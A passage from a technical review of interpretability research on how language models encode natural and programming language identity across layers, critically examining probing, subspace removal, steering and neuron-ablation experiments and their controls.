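| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 16 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 20 | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100.0 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 9%, so in three of the four models the edit left the frozen probe much closer to guessing than to its original accuracy. The retrained probe's accuracy, however, stayed above 99.7% at every layer, rank and strength tested, including the removal of 100 directions.

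Punglia and colleagues also tried removing only part of the component inside the subspace, for example half of it. A retrained probe could hardly fail to identify the language after this, because partial removal shrinks the differences between languages without eliminating them, and the probe can compensate with larger weights. Only complete removal tests whether the subspace contains all the information about language identity.

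The collapse of a frozen probe is poor evidence that a subspace is specific to language. In Qwen2.5, removing the pooled PCA directions did almost as much damage as removing the language-mean directions, and in Qwen3 and GLM-Z1 it did more. This control is more informative than the random one, in which deleting ten arbitrary directions had no effect. R1-Distill is the exception, because removing the language-based directions there lowered the probe's score by a few points, while removing the pooled ones barely changed it.

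The threshold problem from the example with totals of −1 and +1 may explain part of the collapse. The probe experiments used the first projection formula, which sets the removed component to 0 rather than to its average. High-variance directions may also have averages far from 0, in which case deleting them shifts all the probe's scores together. Deleting ten random directions would not reveal this shift, because they contain so little of the average activation.

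One result from R1-Distill supports the explanation. The frozen probe was 92.5% accurate after ten directions found by within-item PCA were removed, and 99.5% accurate after 100 were removed. The 100 include the first ten, so the larger edit can't have restored information, but it could have cancelled a shift. Repeating the test with the second formula, which restores the average, would show how much of the collapse remains.

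### Why language survives the removal

The retrained probe's success does not contradict the LEACE theorem, because the language means came from MATH problems and the probes were run on MGSM. Ten directions are enough to span every difference among eleven language means, so removing them makes the means equal on MATH and leaves no language information there that a linear probe can use. Since the probes succeeded on MGSM, its language means must differ along directions that the MATH means do not span.

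Punglia and colleagues are right that neither subspace contains all the language information. The transfer from machine-translated competition problems to professionally translated grade-school problems failed, but the experiment does not show that a ten-dimensional subspace would fail if it were fitted and tested on the same kind of text. The surviving information might be a general part of language identity that the MATH subspace missed, or something specific to MGSM, such as its translators' habits. Retraining the probe on MGSM and testing it on a third collection would help distinguish these possibilities.

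LEACE gave a similar result. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) fitted it on two collections of translated text in twelve languages and tested it on a third, using Llama3.1-8B, gemma3-4b and Qwen3-4B. In their plots, the edited activations for those languages were thoroughly mixed, but a retrained classifier still identified the language about 50% to 80% of the time. For six languages not used in the fitting, it was right almost every time.

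Yamamoto and colleagues suggest the change of texts and overfitting by the classifier as reasons for the remaining accuracy. The first is more convincing, because they tested the classifier on sentences outside its training set, and a classifier that had merely memorised its training sentences would do worse on new ones. The result for the six other languages is easier to explain, because differences among twelve means need not include the direction that separates, say, German from Dutch.

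Removal sometimes transfers to new data. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied two models that match images with captions in many languages. They fitted LEACE on one collection of captions and refitted a language classifier on another. The classifier's accuracy across 13 languages fell from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. Iterative Nullspace Projection left accuracy at 37% to 50% even after deleting 128 dimensions.

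These were output embeddings of short captions, a narrower kind of text than most language models handle, which may be why a dozen directions were enough. Removing them barely changed how well the models found the right image, and removing random directions had a similarly small effect. The task did not seem to depend on language identity, even though it was easy to detect and remove.

### The lowest frozen accuracy comes first

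When Punglia and colleagues repeated the frozen test at every layer, the language-mean method did the most damage at layer 0 or 1, where layer 0 is the output of the first layer, not the embedding. Of their results, this one bears most directly on the hypothesis about early layers. It means that a probe trained on the first activations to include context depended heavily on a ten-dimensional subspace, more than probes in the middle of the network did.

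The damage at layer 0 fits the idea that the early layers encode language along a few prominent directions. But the retrained probe scored above 99.7% there too, so those directions did not hold all the information about language. The researchers ran the pooled and random controls only at the middle layers in the table, so it is unclear whether the damage at layer 0 was specific to language or whether deleting any high-variance directions would have caused it. The threshold problem could also be worse in some layers than in others.

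Script is a further complication. Six of the eleven languages (Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Telugu and Thai) can be identified by their writing systems alone. A probe that detected only the script would get these right and guess among the other five, for an accuracy of about 64%. Much of what the edit removed at layer 0 could therefore have been information about characters and tokens. Running the same test on only the five Latin-script languages (English, German, Spanish, French and Swahili) would reduce this problem.

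The result also doesn't show whether the network uses those early directions. Punglia and colleagues measured each edit's effect at the layer where they applied it and did not pass the edited activations on to the next layer, so the edits could not affect later layers.

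## What happens to the output when the subspace is edited

To find out whether a network uses its language directions, researchers have to edit them, run the remaining layers, and examine the output, because a probe may rely on directions that the later layers do not use.

Suppose German activations average +3 on axis 1 and +1 on axis 2, English activations average −3 and −1, and individual texts vary equally on both axes. A probe would rely mostly on axis 1, where the languages are further apart. Suppose also that the output layer scores "der" higher than "the" by twice the value on axis 2. Deleting axis 1 leaves this difference at 2 for German, so "der" still scores higher. Deleting axis 2 reduces the difference to 0, so the two words score equally, even though a retrained probe could still identify the language from axis 1.

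If an edit during generation changes "der" to "the" without changing the meaning, later layers depend on something the edit changed. If the output becomes nonsense, the edit may simply have damaged the activations. If nothing changes, the later layers may not use the edited directions, or they may recover the language from others. An edit at layer 20 does not test how layers 1 to 19 used the language.

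### Steering along the first principal component

Goncharov and colleagues wanted to stop models from switching languages by accident. They took the first principal component *v* of parallel text at each layer and changed every token's activation along it:

```
h′ = h − s (h·v) v
```

A strength *s* of 1 removes the component along *v*, 0.5 halves it, and 2 reverses its sign.

The test of the edit used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1,000 English excerpts from TED talks, with the second half of each translated into another language. The edit was meant to make the model's next-token probabilities after the mixed text resemble those after the English original. The gap was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The accuracy column in the table is for a probe that used only the first component at the last layer.

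| Language mixed with English | Probe accuracy | Divergence before | Divergence after | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98% | 8.94 | 5.19 | −2.9 |
| Russian | 99% | 7.78 | 5.43 | −2.2 |
| Spanish | 95% | 6.37 | 5.86 | −1.4 |
| Hindi | 98% | 8.73 | 8.73 | 0 |

The divergence fell by 42% for Chinese but only 8% for Spanish. In a Spanish example, the edit replaced likely next words such as "muy", "bastante" and "tan" with "very", "quite" and "so", which suggests that it changed the language more than the meaning.

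The first component identified Hindi as accurately as Chinese, but none of the edit strengths searched worked better than leaving the activations unchanged. A direction can therefore distinguish two languages very accurately and still be useless for switching the output from one to the other.

The paper describes the edit as removing the language component, which makes the negative strengths puzzling. According to the formula, a strength of −2.9 multiplies the component by 3.9. If the software used the opposite sign, it multiplied the component by −1.9, which would move Chinese activations to the English side if zero lies between the two languages. The opposite sign would explain the results better, but it wouldn't remove the component either.

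Goncharov and colleagues steered only the final layers, because their plots showed loose language clusters in the early layers and tight ones in the last layers. They conclude that early layers mainly represent meaning, but the plots show only where language dominates the variance, and they didn't test whether editing earlier layers would work.

### Late features and their early inputs

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from the final layers to trace where their language information comes from. They trained small models, including GPT-2-style networks with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each model, they then trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward parts using sparse features.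 Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one.

For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to later features, holding the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed. One prompt was "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", with French and German versions. A small group of late features, each active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language, strongly influenced the language of the next word. These features received input from early features and the token embeddings.

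The researchers also edited these late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, at the values they take on a translated prompt. The desired word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only when the researchers also changed other features or searched for the right edit strength. The result supports a causal role for the late features, though editing them did not reliably change the output language.

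The evidence for the early part of the path is weaker. Harrasse and colleagues traced it through calculated contributions, but did not edit an early language direction to test whether the late features responded. They also found that early language-specific features often respond to a single token. A late German feature could therefore add up evidence from "Katze", "schläft" and "Küche" directly, without a compact early subspace in between. The transcoders are also imperfect copies. Their training stopped once they explained more than 70% of the variance, so some language information might travel through the part they miss.

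The paper also reports that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are specific to English too, which looks wrong. It counts a feature as specific to a language if the feature is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Under this rule, a feature can be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences are in each.

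### A few features that switch the language

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026) ran fuller tests of language features on larger models. They began with sparse autoencoder features that are active in nearly every sentence of a language. Many of these respond to punctuation or spacing, so the researchers also ran random token strings through the model and discarded any feature that was just as reliably active on those. Fewer than five features per language typically remained at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

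Projecting a language's two strongest features out of the residual stream, one layer at a time, made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on other languages. The effect was generally larger in later layers, where the features were also more strongly active. Removing the English features, however, changed almost nothing at most layers. Harrasse and colleagues similarly found fewer high-frequency features for a model's dominant language, and suggest that English is the default output.

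To test steering, Wong and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming the language. At each generation step, they added a vector built from the target language's features to the activation at the last token. They scored each method by multiplying the share of outputs in the target language by the translation quality of those outputs. The table gives averages over twelve languages and three collections of text.

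| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| PCA of the target language | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Difference between language means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |

LangFIR has the highest averages, but its results vary a lot between languages. For Dutch in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 2.7, compared with 23.7 for the difference between means. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need translations.

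The difference between means bears more directly on the hypothesis because it is the same kind of edit as the mean shift in XLM-R and uses a single direction for each pair of languages. LangFIR also worked well with only one feature per language in Llama 3.1 8B. One direction can therefore be enough to change the output language, even though removing many directions in other experiments wasn't enough to erase it.

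PCA did badly, but Wong and colleagues applied it only to texts in the target language, so the data contained no contrast between languages. Their result is therefore not evidence against PCA of parallel text, the method Goncharov and colleagues used.

### Suppressing language to improve reasoning

Models usually solve problems better in English than in Swahili or Telugu. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the language-specific part of the activations was interfering with reasoning, so they suppressed the language-mean subspace in the middle layers. They amplified it near the output so that the model could still answer in the right language.

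An edit strength of 0.3 keeps 70% of the component inside the subspace, and a strength of −0.3 enlarges it to 130%. The effect compounds when the edit is repeated at successive layers. If ten layers shared one subspace and wrote nothing new into it, ten edits at 0.3 would leave less than 3% of the original component, and eight further edits at −0.3 would bring it back to only about 23%. Real layers keep writing to the residual stream, so the actual reduction will probably differ.

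Average accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in eleven languages, rose in all ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B to 3.5 for R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. Its fidelity, the share of answers in the language of the question, also rose, from 79.75% to 84.44%. Gains were often larger on tests of common sense and general knowledge, reaching 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the common-sense test.

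Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The paper gives two sets of MGSM results for Qwen2.5-3B. The edit raised average accuracy by 2.2 points from 56.36% in one set, and by 3.2 points from 55.78% in the other. Zhao and colleagues also emphasise improvements in Swahili, where accuracy at least doubled in some cases, but on MGSM R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B went from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 problems solved to 16.

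The paper also claims that the edit outperforms supervised fine-tuning and roughly matches reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit averaged 59.02%, compared with 60.33% for reinforcement learning and 49.09% for fine-tuning. But every fine-tuning score for an individual language is a multiple of ten, as if the researchers had tested that model on only ten problems per language instead of 250. This makes it hard to conclude much from the comparison with fine-tuning.

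In three of the models, Zhao and colleagues varied how much of the subspace they removed. Removing more raised accuracy but made the models answer in English more often. Amplifying the language component lowered accuracy. These results fit the idea that language interferes with reasoning, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models did better because they had switched to English.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

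Punglia and colleagues tested this explanation with a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the question. They tried 37 settings on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the subspace, its rank, the strength of the edit and the method of removing the component. The methods were orthogonal projection, a version of LEACE, and one that shrinks each direction according to how much of its variation appears to come from language. Every setting suppressed language in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it from layer 20 to the last layer, 27.

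| Setting | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Most accurate: ten language-mean directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Best joint accuracy: one language-mean direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Out of 2,750 answers, the most accurate setting produced 81 more correct ones than no edit, but 242 fewer that were both correct and in the right language. This drop would not have been visible from accuracy and fidelity alone. With 65.75% of the answers correct and 80.58% in the right language, the share that were both (joint accuracy) could have been anywhere from 46.33% to 65.75%.

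Accuracy rose under this edit, but the averages do not establish that switching languages caused the increase. About 61% of the answers in a wrong or unidentifiable language were correct, compared with 67% of those in the right language. Switching could still have helped if it happened mostly in languages where the model was weakest, since 61% might be a large improvement there. Comparing each switched answer with the answer to the same problem before the edit would settle this.

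Length limits are another possible cause. Punglia and colleagues stopped each answer after 512 tokens, and without any edit, 78.8% of Telugu answers and 36.8% of Bengali answers reached this limit. The same content usually takes fewer tokens in English than in Telugu, so an edit that shifts the model into English could help it finish the calculation without improving its reasoning. Of the 407 combinations of setting and language, 112 changed the share of truncated answers by more than five percentage points.

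The edit along one direction looks better. It raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, which is only 44 more successful answers, and hardly changed fidelity. However, it was the best of 37 settings, and the researchers chose it on the same problems they used to measure the gain. Only three settings improved joint accuracy at all. Punglia and colleagues say the gain needs confirmation on new data, which seems right.

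### Why the two studies may differ

These results do not refute the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy and fidelity rose together. Zhao and colleagues applied the edit mainly at the final token of the prompt, while Punglia and colleagues edited every prompt token and stopped before the model began its answer. Fidelity also had more room to improve in Zhao and colleagues' study, where about a fifth of the unedited answers were in the wrong language, than in Punglia and colleagues' study, where it could hardly improve at all.

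The choice of strengths matters too. Zhao and colleagues tuned the middle and upper strengths separately for each language. According to Punglia and colleagues, the released code picks the pair with the highest value of

```
2 × (change in accuracy) + (change in fidelity)
```

A search that rewards both measures can find combinations that a fixed setting for all languages would miss. It can also make a useless edit look good if the same problems are used to choose the strengths and report the results. Suppose nine useless settings each changed a language's accuracy by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. The best of the nine would show an average gain of about 1.5 points, similar to many of the published gains. Punglia and colleagues do not claim that this version of the code produced the published figures, and they say explicitly that they are not reinterpreting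 those figures based on their own losses in fidelity. A fair comparison would choose the strengths on one set of problems and measure joint accuracy on another.

### Changing the prompt instead

Punglia and colleagues also tried to get the same gains without editing the activations. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, a question and an answer cue. They replaced the examples and the cue with English or Chinese versions and left the question in its original language. They tested the nine other MGSM languages on four models, one of which they ran both with and without its reasoning mode.

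Switching to English raised accuracy in every case, by 1.1 to 6.5 points. Switching to Chinese raised it in three of five cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Chinese prompt raised accuracy by 3.42 points, but fidelity fell by 95.45 points and joint accuracy by 58.22. Joint accuracy fell in all ten comparisons. Restoring the cue to the original language while keeping the English examples still lowered fidelity by 4 to 49 points, so the language of the examples also affects fidelity.

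The experiment shows that scores can rise by a few points without removing anything from the activations. The edits may still work in a different way, since two different changes can raise a score by the same amount. The comparison is also inexact, because the prompt experiments allowed longer answers than the edits did.

Translating the question as well, so that everything was in English, raised accuracy much more, by 14 to 33 points. If suppressing the language subspace made the model process a Swahili question as it would an English one, we might expect gains closer to these. The much smaller gains suggest that editing does not solve the main problem, which may be that the model understands the question less well in its original language.

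Punglia and colleagues then asked GLM-Z1-9B to answer in the original language while keeping the English examples. In one run, joint accuracy was 72.49% with the new prompt and 70.44% with the original. In a second run with a different random seed, it was 72.04% with the new prompt and 73.78% with the original. The instruction fixed the switch to English, which had lowered joint accuracy to about 15%, but there is no clear evidence that it improved on the original prompt. The original prompt's scores differed by 3.34 points between the two runs, which is more than most of the gains from editing.

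### Which edits reach the early layers

Most of these experiments left the first layers alone, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Layers edited | Includes early layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Goncharov and colleagues, steering | Final layers | No |
| Harrasse and colleagues, replacing features | Late layers | No |
| Wong and colleagues, main steering test in Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 12 or 18 of 32 | No |
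| Wong and colleagues, deleting features | Each layer in turn | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues, comparison of steering layers | From early to late | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, main test | Middle and upper layers | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, comparison of layers | From lower to upper | Yes |
| Punglia and colleagues | 10–19 and 20–27 of 28 | No |

When Zhao and colleagues began the suppression in lower or middle layers, accuracy generally rose and the models kept answering in the right language. When they began it in the upper layers, the models answered in the right language much less often. The early language subspace may have little influence on the output language. Alternatively, attention in a later layer could have brought language information back to the final prompt token, since the edit focused on that token and every earlier token still carried its own language information.

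Deleting early features had a small effect in *LangFIR*, but this result is ambiguous for a similar reason. Wong and colleagues removed two directions at a time, while Punglia and colleagues could still identify the language with retrained probes after removing 100. Other directions may therefore have remained for later layers to use.

Adding a direction avoids this problem because it tests whether later layers respond to that direction. Wong and colleagues compared layers in Llama 3.1 8B and found that steering in the early-to-middle layers put the largest share of outputs in the intended language, while steering in the middle-to-late layers gave better translations. This is the most direct sign here that later layers respond to language information added fairly early. However, the added vector had the same length at every layer, and activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth.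 The early edits may therefore have been stronger relative to the activations, which could explain both the frequent switching and the poorer translations. Scaling the vector to the typical activation length at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

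## How code models encode the programming language

All the removal and editing experiments so far used natural languages. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, ran the first close equivalent for programming languages. They took five models that turn a program into a single vector, including CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and tried to remove information about the programming language from those vectors. Success should make it easier to find the same program written in another language.

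### Removing the language from program vectors

Utpala and colleagues estimated the language part from the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code, using programs that were not translations of one another. They compared three edits:

1. Centring subtracts the mean for a program's language from its vector.
2. Low-rank decomposition finds the leading directions of each language's vectors separately, then projects them out of programs in that language.
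3. Common-specific decomposition is the version of the language-mean method that separates a common part from the language part. It projects the same subspace out of every program.

Before the edits, a linear classifier identified the programming language accurately. Afterwards, its accuracy fell by at least 70% in every model, to near chance for CodeT5+. PCA plots of the CodeT5+ vectors showed separate clusters for Go, Python and C# before the edits but not after.

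The choice of texts probably explains much of why this removal looks so much more complete than the one Punglia and colleagues achieved. Utpala and colleagues estimated the language part and tested the classifier on the same collection, the Stack, whereas Punglia and colleagues used a different collection for each step. An edit that makes the languages' means equal in one sample of the Stack should make them nearly equal in another, leaving a linear classifier almost nothing to separate them by.

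Removing more directions lowered the classifier's accuracy further with the common-specific method, but not consistently with low-rank decomposition. This makes sense because low-rank decomposition doesn't centre the vectors, so its first direction follows the language's average and the later ones mostly follow differences in content.

The search experiments used XLCoST, a collection of programs translated into seven languages. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a search scores 100 if the right program comes first, 50 if second and 10 if tenth. The table gives averages for CodeT5+.

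| Programs searched | No edit | Centring | Low-rank, 10 directions | Common-specific, 9 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, not the query's | 89.51 | 91.35 | 92.18 | 91.14 |
| Several languages, without the query's | 48.99 | 54.99 | 61.33 | 58.13 |
| Several languages, with the query's | 29.89 | 34.62 | 36.75 | 41.65 |

The edits helped most when the search covered several languages. Without an edit, a Python query tends to return unrelated Python programs ahead of the correct C program. The language directions came from the Stack and the searches used XLCoST, so at least part of the language component transfers between collections. But the best edit recovered only about 12 of the 60 points lost between the first row and the last. Some of that loss comes from having more programs to search, but much of the preference for the query's own language probably remained.

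The edits did not help UniXcoder, whose training already aligns different languages, and they helped the other models only a little after similar training. English behaved like another language in that, when the queries were English descriptions of programs, scores rose only if the edit also removed the English component from the query.

One of the largest gains is hard to attribute to language. With the vector for CodeBERT's first token, the common-specific method raised the average score from 47.23 to 73.45 when all the programs searched were in one language, so programs in the wrong language can't have outranked the right answer. The query's language component might still have favoured some candidates over others, or deleting any six prominent directions might have helped as much. Utpala and colleagues did not report a control to distinguish these explanations.

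A better search score is also weak evidence that the information left in the vector is the program's meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested search on XLCoST with TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. TF-IDF had the highest mean reciprocal rank for five of the seven query languages, because translated programs in XLCoST keep their variable names. Removing information about braces and semicolons from a program's vector could therefore raise the score by making the shared names more prominent. The same paper found that removing only the first principal component from a neural model's vectors hardly changed the score.

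### Readable at almost every layer

Utpala and colleagues used only the final output of each model, so their results don't cover the early layers. Later work examined every layer and included models that generate code. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* trained probes on StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using 7,735 solutions to programming-contest problems in eleven languages. Its language probes achieved near-maximum macro-F1 scores at almost every layer. Macro-F1 weights each language equally, so a probe could not have scored so well by recognising only the common ones.

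A second set of probes predicted the topics of the problems. They performed best slightly past the middle of the network in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, while StarEncoder had a flatter curve and a later peak. Depth therefore visibly affects how well a probe can predict a program's topic, but has almost no effect on how well it can predict the programming language. Any claim that code models encode the language specifically in their early layers needs evidence other than probe performance.

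The same study shows that program length can distort comparisons between languages. Its Rust solutions averaged 1,705 characters and its Python ones 279. Before any correction, languages whose solutions were similar in length tended to have more similar average activations. The study therefore restricted its geometric comparisons to solutions of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the largest ratio between two languages' average lengths from about 6 to 1.6. It describes no such restriction for the probes, so some of their accuracy may come from length. The study also kept only the shortest accepted solution to each problem in each language, which may have favoured programs containing unusually little besides syntax.

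### Variance from language and from function

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the programming language is more prominent at some depths than at others. They had each model solve 20 small tasks in ten languages, including Python, Java, OCaml and Haskell. At every layer, they measured how much of the variance in the activations came from the language and how much came from what the program computes.

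Because every function appears in every language, the two sources can be separated by averaging. The language effect is the difference between a language's average over all functions and the overall average, and the function effect is the same thing with the roles reversed. These are the terms g(ℓ) and c(i) from the earlier sum, with functions as the items. Here is an example with two functions, two languages and a single coordinate:

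| Layer | Sum, Python | Product, Python | Sum, Java | Product, Java | Language's share | Function's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 80% | 20% |
| Middle | −2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 20% | 80% |

In both rows, the Python average is 2 and the Java average is 6. The language's share falls only because the two functions move further apart.

Christensen and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real models. Function accounted for more of the variance than language in the middle layers, and language accounted for more in the earlier and later layers. They present the shares as curves and give no percentages in the text, so the result shows which effect is larger but not the exact size of either.

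Pythia-6.9B, a model without extensive training on code, served as a control. It showed signs of the same rise and fall, but language dominated its variance at every depth. Language can therefore be prominent even in a model that isn't good at programming. The stronger models seem to add a representation of the computation that is large enough to overtake language. But this single control can't establish that training on code causes the difference, because Pythia is also smaller and older than the main models.

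The comparison between the two shares favors function. If the activations were pure noise, twenty functions and ten languages would produce shares of about 9.5% and 4.5%, because there are 19 independent differences between twenty averages and only 9 between ten. Function therefore has to exceed language by more than a factor of two before the gap means much. This bias is the same at every layer, so it can't explain why the order of the two shares changes with depth. The size of the function effect also depends on the choice of tasks, and a set of near-identical tasks would have made language look dominant through more layers.

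This result supports the second of the three meanings of "early" distinguished before, that language is dominant early. It is also consistent with a low-dimensional subspace, but that is guaranteed because the averages for ten languages can't span more than nine dimensions. PCA without labels could miss those dimensions, depending on how the language variance is spread among them. If it were spread evenly over nine directions and the function variance were concentrated in one, the first component could encode the function even where language had the larger total variance.

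### Neurons for single languages

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that respond to one programming language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* measured how often each neuron in the feed-forward parts of CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was active in English and in eleven programming languages, one of which was HTML. It scaled each neuron's frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

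```
entropy = −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ
```

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. If the only languages are Python and Java, a neuron active on 60% of the tokens in each has an entropy of 0.69, while one active on 60% of Python tokens and 3% of Java tokens has an entropy of 0.19.

Most of the neurons selected as language-specific were in layers 0 to 4 of 32, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. But a neuron could be selected for more than one language, and those selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31. Early neurons may respond to tokens that a few languages share, such as braces, while late neurons may help produce syntax specific to one language. This would match the results for natural languages, where language-specific features are common near the output, although a probe can identify the language from the first layer.

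The study then switched off each language's neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language. For Java and C#, it found no set of neurons for which switching them off clearly harmed that language more than the others. In Llama 3.1, these two languages' activations also aligned best with those of other programming languages. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons had a large effect specific to their language.

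The contest-solution probes identified eleven languages almost perfectly in CodeLlama, which suggests that the model does distinguish Java from C#. A language can have its own direction in activation space even if no single neuron is specific to it.

The results also depend on how the neurons are chosen. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* repeated the entropy method on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the share of programming problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts. Switching off the neurons it selected for Java raised the Java score from 49.39% to 51.51%, and doing the same for JavaScript raised the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 47.06%.

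The study proposed a different score, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that activation, takes the absolute value, and averages the result over programs in a language. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and small changes to it would affect the prediction. To count as specific to a language, a neuron had to score at least 1.5 times as high for that language as for any other. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved in each language after the researchers switched off that language's neurons or an equal number of random ones.

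| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, no edit | Specific neurons off | Random neurons off | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no edit | Specific neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.56 | 6.71 | 31.10 | 79.27 | 40.24 | 73.17 |
| Java | 49.39 | 27.44 | 51.22 | 76.83 | 40.24 | 71.95 |
| Python | 46.34 | 7.93 | 37.80 | 76.83 | 43.90 | 54.88 |
| Go | 34.76 | 4.27 | 32.93 | 71.34 | 4.27 | 57.98 |
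| JavaScript | 40.85 | 23.17 | 40.24 | 98.17 | 79.87 | 94.51 |

Switching off the language-specific neurons did more damage than switching off random ones in all ten cases, even though each set made up less than 0.4% of the model's neurons. The most striking result was in Llama, where switching off 315 neurons destroyed most of its ability to write Go but barely changed its Python score. Other sets were less selective. Switching off Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.85% to 9.15%, although JavaScript hardly changed when Qwen2.5-Coder's Python neurons were switched off.

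Java does have specific neurons by this measure. The apparent conflict with the earlier finding may arise because the second study's five languages did not include C#. A neuron that responds equally to Java and C# could pass the 1.5 test only because C# was left out. It is still unknown whether anything in these models is specific to Java alone.

A fall in the number of solved problems also doesn't show that the neurons encode language identity. A neuron in a late layer might simply raise the probability of `:=`, which Go uses to declare variables. Without that neuron, the model could still represent the language as Go but produce programs that don't compile. A single wrong token can make a program fail every test, so this score is very sensitive to such damage.

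### What keywords, indentation and braces could explain

Almost all of these results could arise without the model representing anything about "Java" beyond the tokens in Java programs. Suppose braces and semicolons make up 10% of the tokens in each Java program and never occur in the Python ones. Averaging over tokens at layer 0 then gives each Java program a vector that includes a tenth of the average embedding of those tokens. A probe can detect that difference before the model has computed anything, and it would score near-perfectly at almost every layer as long as the residual stream still carries the original tokens.

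The tokens `{`, `}`, `;`, `def` and `end` could make the language look low-dimensional. Their embeddings span at most five dimensions, so the average embeddings for many languages could differ mostly within those five. These tokens could also make language dominate the variance, because every Java program has braces whatever it computes. Indentation is a subtler cue, since programmers indent Java too. But in Python a colon, a line break and a run of spaces regularly occur together, and attention in the first layer could detect the combination.

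In Christensen and colleagues' experiment, the prompt named the language and the model wrote a program in it, so either the name or the syntax could have contributed to the language effect. The effect rises near the output, as we would expect from a model choosing its next token in a particular language. The bottom-layer neurons may detect particular keywords and the top-layer neurons may produce them.

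Some direct evidence suggests that early layers of code models represent surface features of the text. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) grouped activations into clusters and found that many early-layer clusters formed around shared lexical properties. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, a probe identified a token's grammatical role most accurately in the earliest layers. Its accuracy was lowest near layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 36 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then rose again towards the output. The language effect in Christensen and colleagues' curves has roughly the same shape, which is a reason to suspect that both measure syntax.

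The depth at which code models encode syntax can vary between models, so "syntax comes early" is not a safe generalisation. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared prompts that used a keyword such as `for` in an actual loop with prompts that put it in a string, a comment or a variable name. The share of neurons that were reliably active for the construct but not for the misplaced keyword peaked at layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for both Python and Rust.

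On average, only 7% of the neurons active for a Python construct in Qwen2.5-Coder, and 10% in DeepSeek-Coder, were inactive for the misplaced keyword. For Rust, the figures were 22% and 20%. Some of the neurons active in both cases probably respond to any code. Even so, a neuron that is reliably active for Python loops will usually also be active for a misplaced "for", so its activity doesn't show that a loop is present.

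### Changing the surface and keeping the language

Researchers could find out how much of a language subspace is surface syntax by changing the surface while leaving the language alone, much as Karne did by writing Serbian in two scripts. Three kinds of change remove different cues:

| Change | Cue it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names with random strings | Naming habits, such as `max_value` in Python and `maxValue` in Java | Keywords, punctuation, layout |
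| Reformat the program | Line length, spacing, position of braces | Keywords, names, most punctuation |
| Mask keywords and punctuation | The most obvious markers of the language | Names, order of operations, layout |

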